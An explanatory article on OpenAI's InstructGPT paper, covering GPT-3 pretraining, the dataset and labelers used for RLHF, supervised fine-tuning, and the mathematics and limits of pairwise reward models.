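# InstructGPT: the alignment paper that published the recipe behind ChatGPT

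## GPT-3, instructions and learning from human feedback

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI made by training its earlier model GPT-3 further on human judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's own attempts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the results until it mostly did what users asked. The contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) to the output of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Before the paper came out, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) that the InstructGPT models were now the default on its paid service. Later that year OpenAI used nearly the same method to make ChatGPT.

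### Next-token prediction and GPT-3

GPT-3 processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and feeds the longer text back in, repeating this until the output reaches a stopping point.

Training runs the same operation over text that people have already written. For a passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

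$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A token that the model rated at one in two adds about 0.69 to the sum, and a token that it rated at one in a hundred adds about 4.6. Training therefore pushes the parameters toward whatever makes real text less surprising. Nobody has to label anything, because each page supplies its own right answers.

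Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, applied this procedure to 300 billion tokens. About three-fifths of the training mix came from a crawl of the public web, which they filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from a second web collection, two sets of books and English-language Wikipedia. The model, GPT-3, had ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model that used all of its parameters on every token. A model that has learned only to predict text is called a base model.

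Brown and colleagues tested how well a base model could perform tasks with no further training. Their main technique, few-shot prompting, was to write the task as an unfinished document. For translation, the document might contain a few dozen English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English sentence. The most likely continuation is a translation of that last sentence. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples in the prompt and 71.2% with them. With examples, it outscored every system that had been trained for the task and, like GPT-3, had no documents to consult.

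Brown and colleagues also ran into an early form of the problem that InstructGPT was meant to fix. In the LAMBADA test, a model must supply the last word of a passage. A language model has no way to detect that the passage should end there, so it gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. When they recast the test as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with several worked examples, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. With only one worked example, it fell to 72.5%. The model's parameters were the same in all three cases, and only the cues about what text should follow differed.

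Twenty months before OpenAI announced InstructGPT, Brown and colleagues noted in their list of GPT-3's limitations that its training objective gives every token equal weight, regardless of importance. They added that a virtual assistant might be better understood as taking "goal-directed actions rather than just making predictions". Their proposed remedies included learning the objective from humans and further training with reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward.

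### What GPT-3 did with an instruction

One of the samples that Ouyang and colleagues printed is in French. Its prompt is for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more prompts, for stories about a child who wants to know everything about the games of the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant age, and a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. InstructGPT returned a story in which the frog, lost and exhausted, jumps into a time machine and comes out on a starry night in the past.

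GPT-3's output is a reasonable continuation of the prompt. On the web, a line that begins "write a short story about" presumably often sits in a list of writing exercises, where the next line is another exercise. The loss function above rewards that guess. A larger base model will make the guess more skilfully, but this doesn't help someone who wanted a story about a frog. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* includes an example of the same behaviour in English. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 responded with requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old.

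These failures did not always mean that GPT-3 lacked the ability. Given a short Python function and a question about the purpose of one of its lists, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options instead of answering. Yet Ouyang and colleagues report that it does answer that question about half the time. OpenAI said the new training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that users had struggled to elicit through prompts. It reasoned that the extra training could teach GPT-3 little that was new, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training.

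The samples illustrate the behaviour but don't show how common it was. Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts by hand, though not the outputs, and they gave GPT-3 no worked examples, which would have steered it toward an answer. They also didn't measure how often either model followed instructions in other languages. InstructGPT was less reliable in French than the French sample about a frog suggests, since it often answered in English when given instructions in another language.

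### The API and the Playground

Outside developers used GPT-3 through OpenAI's API (application programming interface), which let their software send text to a model on computers that OpenAI controlled and receive text in return. OpenAI (2020) opened this "text in, text out" interface as a private beta on 11 June 2020. In the launch post, the company explained that the model would try to match the pattern in the prompt, and that customers could "program" it by showing it a few examples. It gave three reasons for selling access rather than releasing the models: the income would pay for research, the models were too large and expensive for most organisations to run, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused them.

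Nine months after the service launched, OpenAI counted more than 300 applications that used GPT-3 and an average output of 4.5 billion words a day. On 18 November 2021, OpenAI removed the waiting list, so developers in supported countries could start immediately after signing up (OpenAI, 2021).

Alongside the programming interface, OpenAI ran a web page called the Playground, where a person could type a prompt and read the completion without writing code. Developers used it to try out ideas before building them into a product. Customers learned to write prompts as text for GPT-3 to continue. In one schematic GPT-3 prompt from Ouyang and colleagues, a user who wants names for a baby boy types a heading, then "1. Alfred", "2. Theo" and a bare "3." for the model to fill in. Their example prompts for the early InstructGPT models read more like requests to a person, such as one asking for five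 ideas on how to regain enthusiasm for a career.

OpenAI put early InstructGPT models on its API in January 2021, after training them only on human-written answers. Whenever a user switched to one of them in the Playground, a web interface for experimenting with models, a message warned that OpenAI might use the prompts to train future models. Ouyang and colleagues took their customer prompts from these Playground users and left out traffic from customers' finished products, because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground.

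### What the paper means by alignment

In AI safety, "alignment" often means making very capable AI systems pursue what people value. Ouyang and colleagues used the term more narrowly, calling a model aligned when it acts as the user intends. That intention includes the explicit instruction and implicit expectations, such as that the answer is true and not biased, toxic or otherwise harmful.

OpenAI's researchers wanted their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, three terms they took from a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues. A *helpful* model helps the user solve the task. An *honest* one does not fabricate information or mislead the user. A *harmless* one does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. By this standard, training a model to predict the next token on a web page is "misaligned", because that objective differs from following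 instructions helpfully and safely. The word describes a mismatch between what OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to do and what its customers wanted from it, and does not imply that the model had a hostile purpose.

Two of the three criteria, honesty and harmlessness, are hard to measure. Testing honesty requires comparing a model's output with its beliefs, but nobody could determine what GPT-3 believed, so the researchers checked whether its statements were true. Harm depends on what people later do with an output, so they asked narrower questions, such as whether a reply would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. The criteria also conflict whenever a user asks for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, and they write that perhaps the models' greatest limitation is that in most cases they follow an instruction even if doing so could lead to real harm.

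Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The contractors who judged the outputs had not written the customers' prompts and had to infer what those customers wanted. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' guidelines and decided hard cases. For most of the project, the customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees and so leaned toward the company's own circles. Ouyang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinctions between instructions, intentions, several kinds of preference, interests and values, and explain that they chose inferred intention for simplicity. They do not claim that their contractors or customers are the right people to ask.

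### The method in three stages

The method needs a base model, a collection of prompts and a team of labelers to supply human judgments. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this work.

1. In supervised fine-tuning, labelers write demonstrations, which are good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trains GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. To build a reward model, labelers rank several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trains a separate model to give any output a score that predicts their preferences.
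3. In reinforcement learning, the model from the first stage generates answers to further prompts, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts it so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

OpenAI can repeat the second and third stages, with labelers ranking the newest model's outputs each time. Using human preferences as a reward signal in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the same researchers had published work years earlier applying it to simulated robots and Atari games, and then to summarising text. Ouyang and colleagues extended it to the wide range of tasks that paying customers brought.

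### Authors and dates

The paper has twenty authors and was a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team, led by Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike. Two of the twenty had left OpenAI by the time it appeared. Paul Christiano, one of the nine primary authors, was at the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, and Askell was at Anthropic, a rival AI developer. The co-authors also included someone from the product side of the company, Peter Welinder, who had co-written the post that launched the API.

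The main events run as follows:

- **May 2020:** OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper.
- **11 June 2020:** OpenAI opens the API in private beta.
- **January 2021:** The first InstructGPT models go onto the API, also in beta.
- **27 January 2022:** OpenAI announces InstructGPT and makes it the API's default.
- **4 March 2022:** The authors submit *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to arXiv, a public server for research papers.
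- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which OpenAI (2022) introduced as "a sibling model to InstructGPT".

In the January announcement, OpenAI called InstructGPT the first application of its alignment research to its product. Combining the two led to two disputes. One is over whether the research, and the decision to publish it, sped up the race among companies to build chatbots, or whether those companies would have built them at about the same time anyway. Settling this would require knowing what rivals already had and what they took from the paper.

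The other dispute is whether the work was progress in alignment at all. Ouyang and colleagues presented RLHF as a building block in several proposals for aligning systems more capable than humans, and they valued the practical feedback from testing it on real users. They also conceded that their approach does not directly address the problems that arise only with such systems. A sceptic can accept every measurement in the paper and still hold that OpenAI had found a way to make a better product without making progress on the harder problem.

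## The prompts, the labelers and supervised fine-tuning

OpenAI could pay people to write the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, but finding prompts for them to answer was harder. Customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions and had little reason to until a model followed them, but OpenAI needed such instructions to train that model. Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked labelers to write the first prompts themselves.

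The labelers wrote three kinds of prompt. For *plain* prompts, they made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For *few-shot* prompts, they wrote one instruction and several worked examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets marked positive or negative. They based *user-based* prompts on applications to the API's waiting list, in which people had described what they wanted to build. To protect the applicants, one labeler first rewrote the applications as general tasks.

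OpenAI trained a first model on the labelers' answers and put it on the API. People who tried it in the Playground typed the kind of instructions OpenAI had lacked, and these users were the main source of new prompts for most of the project.

### What the datasets contained

Ouyang and colleagues built separate datasets for the supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reward model and PPO stages. The PPO dataset contains only prompts, without demonstrations or rankings.

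| Dataset | Labeler-written training prompts | Customer training prompts | All training prompts | Validation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | 1,653 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | 17,887 |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | 16,185 |

Customers wrote 80% of the reward model's training prompts and all of the PPO prompts, but only 11% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's announcement, however, describes the fine-tuning demonstrations as answers to prompts that customers had submitted.

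The labelers also thought up fewer different tasks than the figure of 11,295 suggests. Early in the project, they entered template instructions with worked examples into their software, and the researchers made several training items from each instruction. An instruction with five examples could become five items, each with a different example as the question and the other four above it in the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues do not give the number of distinct instructions.

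Half of the prompts written by labelers were at least 324 tokens long, while half of the demonstrations for them were 18 tokens or fewer, about a dozen words. For customer prompts, the medians were 67 tokens for the prompt and 39 for the demonstration. A long prompt with a very short answer is typical of few-shot classification, so much of the supervised fine-tuning probably trained GPT-3 to imitate labels and brief phrases. Based on the average lengths and the number of prompts, the demonstrations totaled roughly 620,000 tokens, including those set aside for validation, compared with the 300 billion tokens on which OpenAI had originally trained GPT-3.

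Customers most often asked for writing such as stories, advertisements and emails. Labelers put 45.6% of the reward model's prompts in this category, called generation. Open question answering, where the prompt supplies no text to consult, made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4%, rewriting 6.6%, summarization 4.2% and classification 3.5%. The PPO prompts had a similar mix. Ouyang and colleagues give no such breakdown for the SFT prompts, but labelers marked only 0.9% of them as containing sensitive content, compared with 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts, so the demonstrations gave GPT-3 few examples of how to handle sensitive requests.

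The researchers removed near-duplicates from the customers' prompts by looking for ones that began with the same long stretch of text. This would catch a customer who sent one template many times with different material at the end. They also limited how many prompts could come from one source. The cap was 200 per user ID according to the main text and roughly 200 per organization according to the appendix, which is stricter for a company with several accounts. Few customers can have come near either limit, because the average contribution to the reward model's training set was 5.35 prompts. That average implies about 5,000 customers. The researchers kept each customer's prompts together when they divided the data, so no customer appeared in both the training and test sets.

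OpenAI also had human annotators filter personal information from the training prompts. A language classifier identified about 96% of the whole dataset as English, but the researchers suspected the true share was 99% or higher.

### The labelers

OpenAI found its roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data to AI developers. Earlier OpenAI projects had asked labelers to judge summaries. Customers' prompts covered a far wider range and were sometimes sexual, violent or political, so the researchers set a screening test with four parts:

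- **Flagging sensitive text.** Candidates marked which prompts and outputs could provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers measured how often the candidates agreed with their own marks.
- **Ranking outputs.** Candidates ranked several outputs for the same customer prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- **Writing sensitive demonstrations.** Candidates answered prompts that called for tact, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 7.
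- **Coverage of groups.** Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers used soft cutoffs of about 75% agreement on the first two tasks and an average of 6 out of 7 on the demonstrations, then made the final choice by judgment. They wanted a team that could spot offence against many groups. They could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so they relied on the candidates' own account of what they could recognise.

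OpenAI kept the team of labelers small because many of the contractors worked on the task full-time and the researchers wanted to stay in close contact with them. New labelers received training and detailed instructions for each task, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when it was collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final tests.

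Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About three-quarters of them were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The respondents were 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, which corresponds to four, four and three people among 18 answers, with one person from each of seven other countries. With so few answers, these percentages are a rough guide to the team of 40. More than half of the respondents gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. The published results have no South Asian category, which may be why Ouyang and colleagues describe the labelers as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia.

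Of the 19 labelers who answered their employer's voluntary survey, 17 agreed that their pay was fair and two were neutral, though those who answered may have been more content than those who didn't. Ouyang and colleagues do not state the rate. NBC News later reported that OpenAI paid contractors as little as $15 an hour, according to Techzine's *OpenAI pays human contractors as little as $15 an hour*. The News International adds that they received no benefits and names one of them as Savreux. Ouyang and colleagues thank an Alexej Savreux among their labelers, so the $15 rate may apply to some of the InstructGPT team, but both articles are about work on ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, describes Kenyan workers who helped remove toxic content from ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues mention no such workforce.

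When two labelers judged the same pair of outputs, they agreed 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. Ouyang and colleagues call this quite high for such a complex task and compare it with the 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries. Random choices would agree 50% of the time if neither labeler declared a tie. The researchers also hired a second group from the same vendors, without giving them the screening test or using their work for training. This group agreed slightly more often, 77.3% of the time, so the screening test does not seem to have produced the agreement.

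### Imitating the demonstrations

With the demonstrations in hand, the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. Ouyang and colleagues print no formula for this stage, but supervised fine-tuning normally uses the loss from next-token prediction, applied to the answer. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, it is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

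Training lowers this number by making the labeler's exact words more probable. The formula treats the demonstration as the only right answer, including any mistakes in it. For one prompt in the dataset, the labeler had to name one encouraging and one discouraging trend in a news report on American unemployment. The labeler wrote that jobless claims had risen from 860,000 to 870,000, although the report gives the earlier figure as 866,000. A model that imitated this answer perfectly would repeat the error.

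The researchers trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, or full passes through the data. They updated the 175-billion-parameter model after every eight examples, for a total of about 25,000 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, started at about five millionths and fell to a tenth of that by the end. They had tried five starting rates for this model and seven for each of the two smaller ones, with 1.3 billion and 6 billion parameters. Training the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself.

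Sixteen epochs is longer than developers would usually train a model. They usually measure the loss on held-out data after each epoch and stop when it begins to rise, because a rise suggests that the model is memorising its training examples. For these models the loss began to rise after one epoch, but labelers preferred the output of models that had trained for longer, and the reward model gave those models higher scores. OpenAI researchers had seen the same pattern of overfitting in earlier work on summarising books.

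Ouyang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but the formula suggests a reason. Validation loss measures how much probability the model gives to one labeler's wording. There are many good ways to write a story about a frog, and a model that strongly favours one way of writing it will give low probability to the others. Its loss rises even if its stories improve. When labelers rate the model, they judge only the text it produces.

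The researchers chose among their SFT models by reward-model score because they had found that it predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. The SFT models in the paper's results learned only from demonstrations, but the reward model used to select them was trained on comparisons, so the first of the three stages depended partly on the second. An SFT model chosen by validation loss alone would probably have been a weaker baseline for reinforcement learning to beat.

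Although the main text describes applying PPO to "the SFT model", an appendix shows that reinforcement learning began from separately trained models rather than those SFT models. The starting models went through the demonstrations only twice, and 10% of their training mix was ordinary text of the kind GPT-3 had first learned from. The researchers chose their learning rates for low validation loss on both kinds of text, without using the reward model. They also tried one epoch instead of two, and mixes with no ordinary text or with 50%. Only the 10% mix stood out, and the final results did not seem very sensitive to the choice.

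| | SFT baseline | Starting model for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the demonstrations | 16 | 2 |
| Ordinary text in the training mix | None reported | 10% |
| Basis for selection | Reward-model score | Low loss on demonstrations and ordinary text |

Comparing InstructGPT with the SFT baseline therefore shows how the full method performs against a model well tuned to imitate demonstrations, not how reinforcement learning changed a single model.

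### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues note that the labelers made their choices as paid workers, under instructions from the people who hired them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)*, a book on the method, lists as an open question whether professional crowd-workers follow their instructions or their own values.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles that labelers can play. Under *extension*, they stand in for the designers and try to judge as the designers would. Under *evidence*, they help the designers learn something, such as whether a statement is true or what a community considers offensive. Under *authority*, their decisions carry weight because of who they are, somewhat as a jury's do. The role affects how designers should treat disagreement among labelers. Designers who use labelers as an extension can overrule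 them and dismiss their differences as noise, but designers who want to know what a population thinks should treat those differences as part of the answer.

Most of OpenAI's arrangements fit extension. Coyne treats testing annotators against the designers' own labels as a clear sign of extension, and half of the screening test did this. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled the hard cases. Inferring what a customer wanted is closer to evidence, because the customer had a real intention that a labeler might read better than a researcher could. Authority fits badly, because Coyne argues that it would require at least a random or representative group, and the researchers picked these 40 labelers for their skill.

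Most of the comparisons were judged by just one labeler each because of cost. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that collecting several judgments per comparison would have helped show where people disagree, and that the average preference may still be the wrong target. They suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, the views of labelers from that group might deserve more weight.

Customers influenced which tasks the model practised through what they typed into the Playground. Their interests could differ from those of the people who used their products. For example, Ouyang and colleagues write, a company may want a model to maximise the time people spend on its platform, which may not be what those people want. Labelers could not detect such a conflict because the labeling software did not show where an output would appear. OpenAI added that training on English instructions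 biased the model toward the cultural values of English-speaking people, even though few of the labelers who answered the survey were American.

As one remedy, Ouyang and colleagues suggest training models that different groups can adjust to their own values. They point out that someone would still have to choose the groups, and that a model built for one group could affect everyone else. They also think it is impossible to train a system that suits everyone's preferences at once.

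All of this assumes that the labelers' answers express preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often do not, because people readily answer questions on which they have no settled view. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets of human feedback, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This finding may not carry over to most of what OpenAI's labelers did, because opinions may be less settled on harm than on whether a summary is accurate. Ouyang and colleagues report how often labelers agreed with one another, but not how often the same labeler would repeat a ranking. Outside researchers cannot check this because OpenAI did not release the comparisons.

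## The reward model

During reinforcement learning, each model OpenAI trained produced hundreds of thousands of answers, far more than its 40 contractors could judge, so the reward model scored them instead. Of two answers to the same prompt, the one the contractors are more likely to prefer should get the higher score.

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. In GPT-3, the last layer produces the next-token probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues replaced it with a layer that outputs one number. The network computes this number at every token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard design, in which developers keep only the number at the final token, when the network has processed the whole answer.

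### From rankings to pairs

The labeling software showed labelers one output at a time. For each output, they rated its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the outputs for the same prompt from best to worst, with ties encouraged for outputs of similar quality.

OpenAI trained the reward model on the labelers' rankings rather than their ratings. People find it hard to put a number on quality, and two labelers may use the same scale differently. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that comparing answers takes less effort.

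In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, labelers compared two outputs at a time. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine outputs per prompt. Most outputs came from models trained only on demonstrations, and some from models that had also been through reinforcement learning. A ranking of $K$ outputs gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four outputs give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Across the 33,207 training prompts, that makes roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, minus ties, which the researchers discarded.

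### From pairs to scores

Turning these pairs into scores requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Let $r(x, y)$ be the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $p$ be the probability that a labeler prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. The odds of that preference are $p/(1-p)$. The assumption is that the logarithm of the odds equals the difference between the two scores:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

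Writing $d$ for the difference and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{e^{d}}{1+e^{d}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} = \sigma(d)$$

where $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. In its original form, every item has a positive strength, and its chance of beating another item is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. Setting each strength to $e^{r}$ produces the formula above.

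Training looks for the parameters that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm of each probability and reversing its sign gives a loss of $-\log\sigma(d)$ for a pair, where $d$ is now the score of the output the labeler preferred minus the score of the other. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this loss for pairs of summaries. Ouyang and colleagues extended it to longer rankings:

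$$L_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i)-r_\theta(x,y_j)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ are the reward model's parameters, and $y_1,\dots,y_K$ are the outputs for one prompt, ranked from best to worst, so the sum runs over every pair with the preferred output first. Training lowers the average of this loss over all prompts. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a ranking of nine outputs from counting more than a ranking of four. This pairwise loss has since become the default for training reward models on comparisons, according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026).

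If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, the formula implies a 73% chance that a labeler prefers it. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the labeler prefers the other. With a difference of 3 points, the implied chance is 95%, and the two losses are 0.05 and 3.05. A wrong prediction therefore adds much more to the loss when the difference in scores is large.

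Suppose a labeler ranks four outputs A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a partly trained reward model scores them 2, 0, 1 and −1. The model scores C above B, but the labeler preferred B.

| Labeler's choice | Score difference | Implied probability of that choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| A over C | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| A over D | 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| B over C | −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
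| B over D | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| C over D | 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

The average loss is 0.37, and the misordered pair accounts for more than half of it. That pair also has the most influence on the next update, because the gradient on a score difference is proportional to the probability the model gave to the response the labeler ranked lower. This probability is 73% for B and C, compared with 5% for A and D. If training swapped the scores of B and C, the average loss would fall to 0.21. Widening all the gaps would then lower it further, since $-\log\sigma(d)$ keeps shrinking as $d$ grows and never reaches zero.

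### Keeping each ranking together

The researchers first split the rankings into pairs, shuffled all the pairs into one dataset and trained the reward model on it. The model overfitted in a single pass. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to repetition. Each output in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so one pass through the shuffled pairs could use it in eight separate updates, much like making several passes through the outputs.

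The pairs also carry less information than the same number of independent comparisons would. Once a labeler has put A above B, B above C and C above D, the order of the other three pairs is determined. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) explains that, under a standard probability model of rankings, pairs with no output in common are independent. Nine outputs form 36 pairs, but at most four can be chosen so that no two share an output.

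OpenAI fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single item in a training batch, so that each output contributed to one update. The reward model stopped overfitting in its first pass through the data and predicted held-out comparisons much better. The change also reduced computation, because the network scored each output once and that score was reused in every pair. Nine outputs needed nine passes through the network, rather than the 36 or more needed to process each pair separately.

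Some information is still lost when a ranking becomes a set of pairs. The ranking could instead be treated as a series of choices, in which the labeler picks the best of four outputs, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analysed both approaches when the true reward is a linear function of known features. Both converge on the true reward as data accumulate, but pairs give less precise estimates from the same amount of data.

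Even with the rankings kept together, OpenAI's researchers could train for only one epoch, because extra epochs clearly worsened the loss on held-out comparisons. Each batch had 64 prompts, and therefore up to 2,304 comparisons, so one epoch took about 520 updates. Raising or lowering the learning rate by as much as half made little difference. The researchers had accepted a rising validation loss in supervised fine-tuning, but it is harder to dismiss in a reward model, because it measures how well the model predicts labelers' choices, which is what the model is trained to do.

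Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, offer an explanation for the damage done by repeated passes. They imagine three options with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first option with the second a thousand times but with the third only once. The third option has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. Whichever option wins, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the model's scores for the two options widens, so training to the end drives the gap toward infinity because of a single comparison. If the third option wins, the model ends up rating it as the best, even though its true score is 0.

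OpenAI's data had a similar weakness, because most comparisons had only one labeler each. The parallel is inexact because a neural network scores every text with the same parameters, while the scores in the three-option example are independent. Evidence from similar answers can therefore offset a stray vote. Stopping after one epoch also limits how far any single vote can widen the gap between two scores.

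### Size, starting point and zero point

OpenAI used one reward model, with 6 billion parameters, to train InstructGPT models of every size. The largest of these had about 29 times as many parameters. In the earlier work on summaries, the reward model was the same size as the model whose answers it scored.

Ouyang and colleagues report that reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss but were less stable in training. Instability mattered because the researchers also used a copy of the reward model as the starting point for PPO's value function, a network that estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. A large reward model and value function would also have greatly increased the computation needed for reinforcement learning. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter model trained stably at a wide range of learning rates and led to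 equally strong final models. Using the same reward model throughout also made it easier to see how the size of the model being trained affected the results.

The phrase "equally strong" is based on those preliminary experiments, for which the paper gives no figures. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) later found that larger reward models and more training data can make reinforcement learning less likely to exploit a reward model's errors. A 6-billion-parameter model may have been the best choice for OpenAI's budget and training methods but still too small for some purposes.

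The paper's main text describes the reward model as starting from the SFT model, but according to the appendix, the final version started from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on nine public datasets, mostly of question answering and reading comprehension. The reasons for this choice were "mostly historical". It probably mattered little, since the researchers got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from an SFT model.

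The reward model's loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. After training, the researchers set the zero point by shifting all the scores by a constant so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. A positive score then means that the reward model rates an answer above the average demonstration. The shift does not make scores comparable across prompts, because labelers only ranked answers to the same prompt. The loss therefore does not determine how a good story about a frog should score relative to a good summary of a news report.

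### Predicting labelers outside the training data

A reward model could fit its training data by learning the tastes of particular labelers. To test for this, Ouyang and colleagues split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, leaving out each group in turn and using three random seeds. The models predicted the choices of the left-out labelers 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for labelers whose judgments were in the training data.

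Guessing would match a labeler's choice 50% of the time, and no reward model could reach 100%, because two labelers agreed only 72.6% of the time. If labelers are interchangeable and ties are set aside, a model that always picked the majority's choice would match an individual labeler between 73% and 84% of the time. The figure would be 84% if labelers disagreed equally often on every pair of responses, and 73% if they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. The reward models were therefore fairly close to the limit, or perhaps almost at it.

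The drop of about 3 points for labelers whose rankings were not used in training suggests that the reward models mostly learned preferences the team shared. The result does not show that people outside the team would agree, because all five groups had passed the same screening test and followed instructions from the same researchers. The accuracy figures also apply only to the kinds of output that labelers had ranked, and reinforcement learning then produces new kinds.

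### What a single score leaves out

The gap between two scores represents how reliably labelers prefer one answer, which can differ from how much better that answer is. Casper and colleagues give an example in which an evaluator always values a safe type of answer at 1, and values a riskier type at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest. The riskier type is worth 4 on average but loses 60% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on those comparisons would score the safe type about 0.4 points higher.

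OpenAI's 1-to-7 ratings contained some information about strength of preference, but the loss didn't use them. For Llama 2, Meta later added a term to the loss that required a wider gap between two responses' scores when labelers preferred one more strongly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because the improvement had diminished at larger scale. Strength of preference may therefore matter less than the example suggests, at least for ordinary chat models.

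A single score also hides disagreement among labelers. Suppose 70% of labelers always prefer a blunt answer and 30% always prefer a gentle one. The loss is lowest when the blunt answer scores 0.85 points higher. The gap would be the same if every labeler chose the blunt answer seven times in ten. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the usual derivation treats such variation as random noise around a shared score. Casper and colleagues argue that this lets the majority win and can disadvantage groups with fewer labelers.

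Some patterns of disagreement can't be represented by any set of scores. If three labelers rank three answers in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No three numbers can reproduce that cycle. Training with the loss above would give the answers equal scores, as if the labelers had no preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a more general model of preference to address this limitation.

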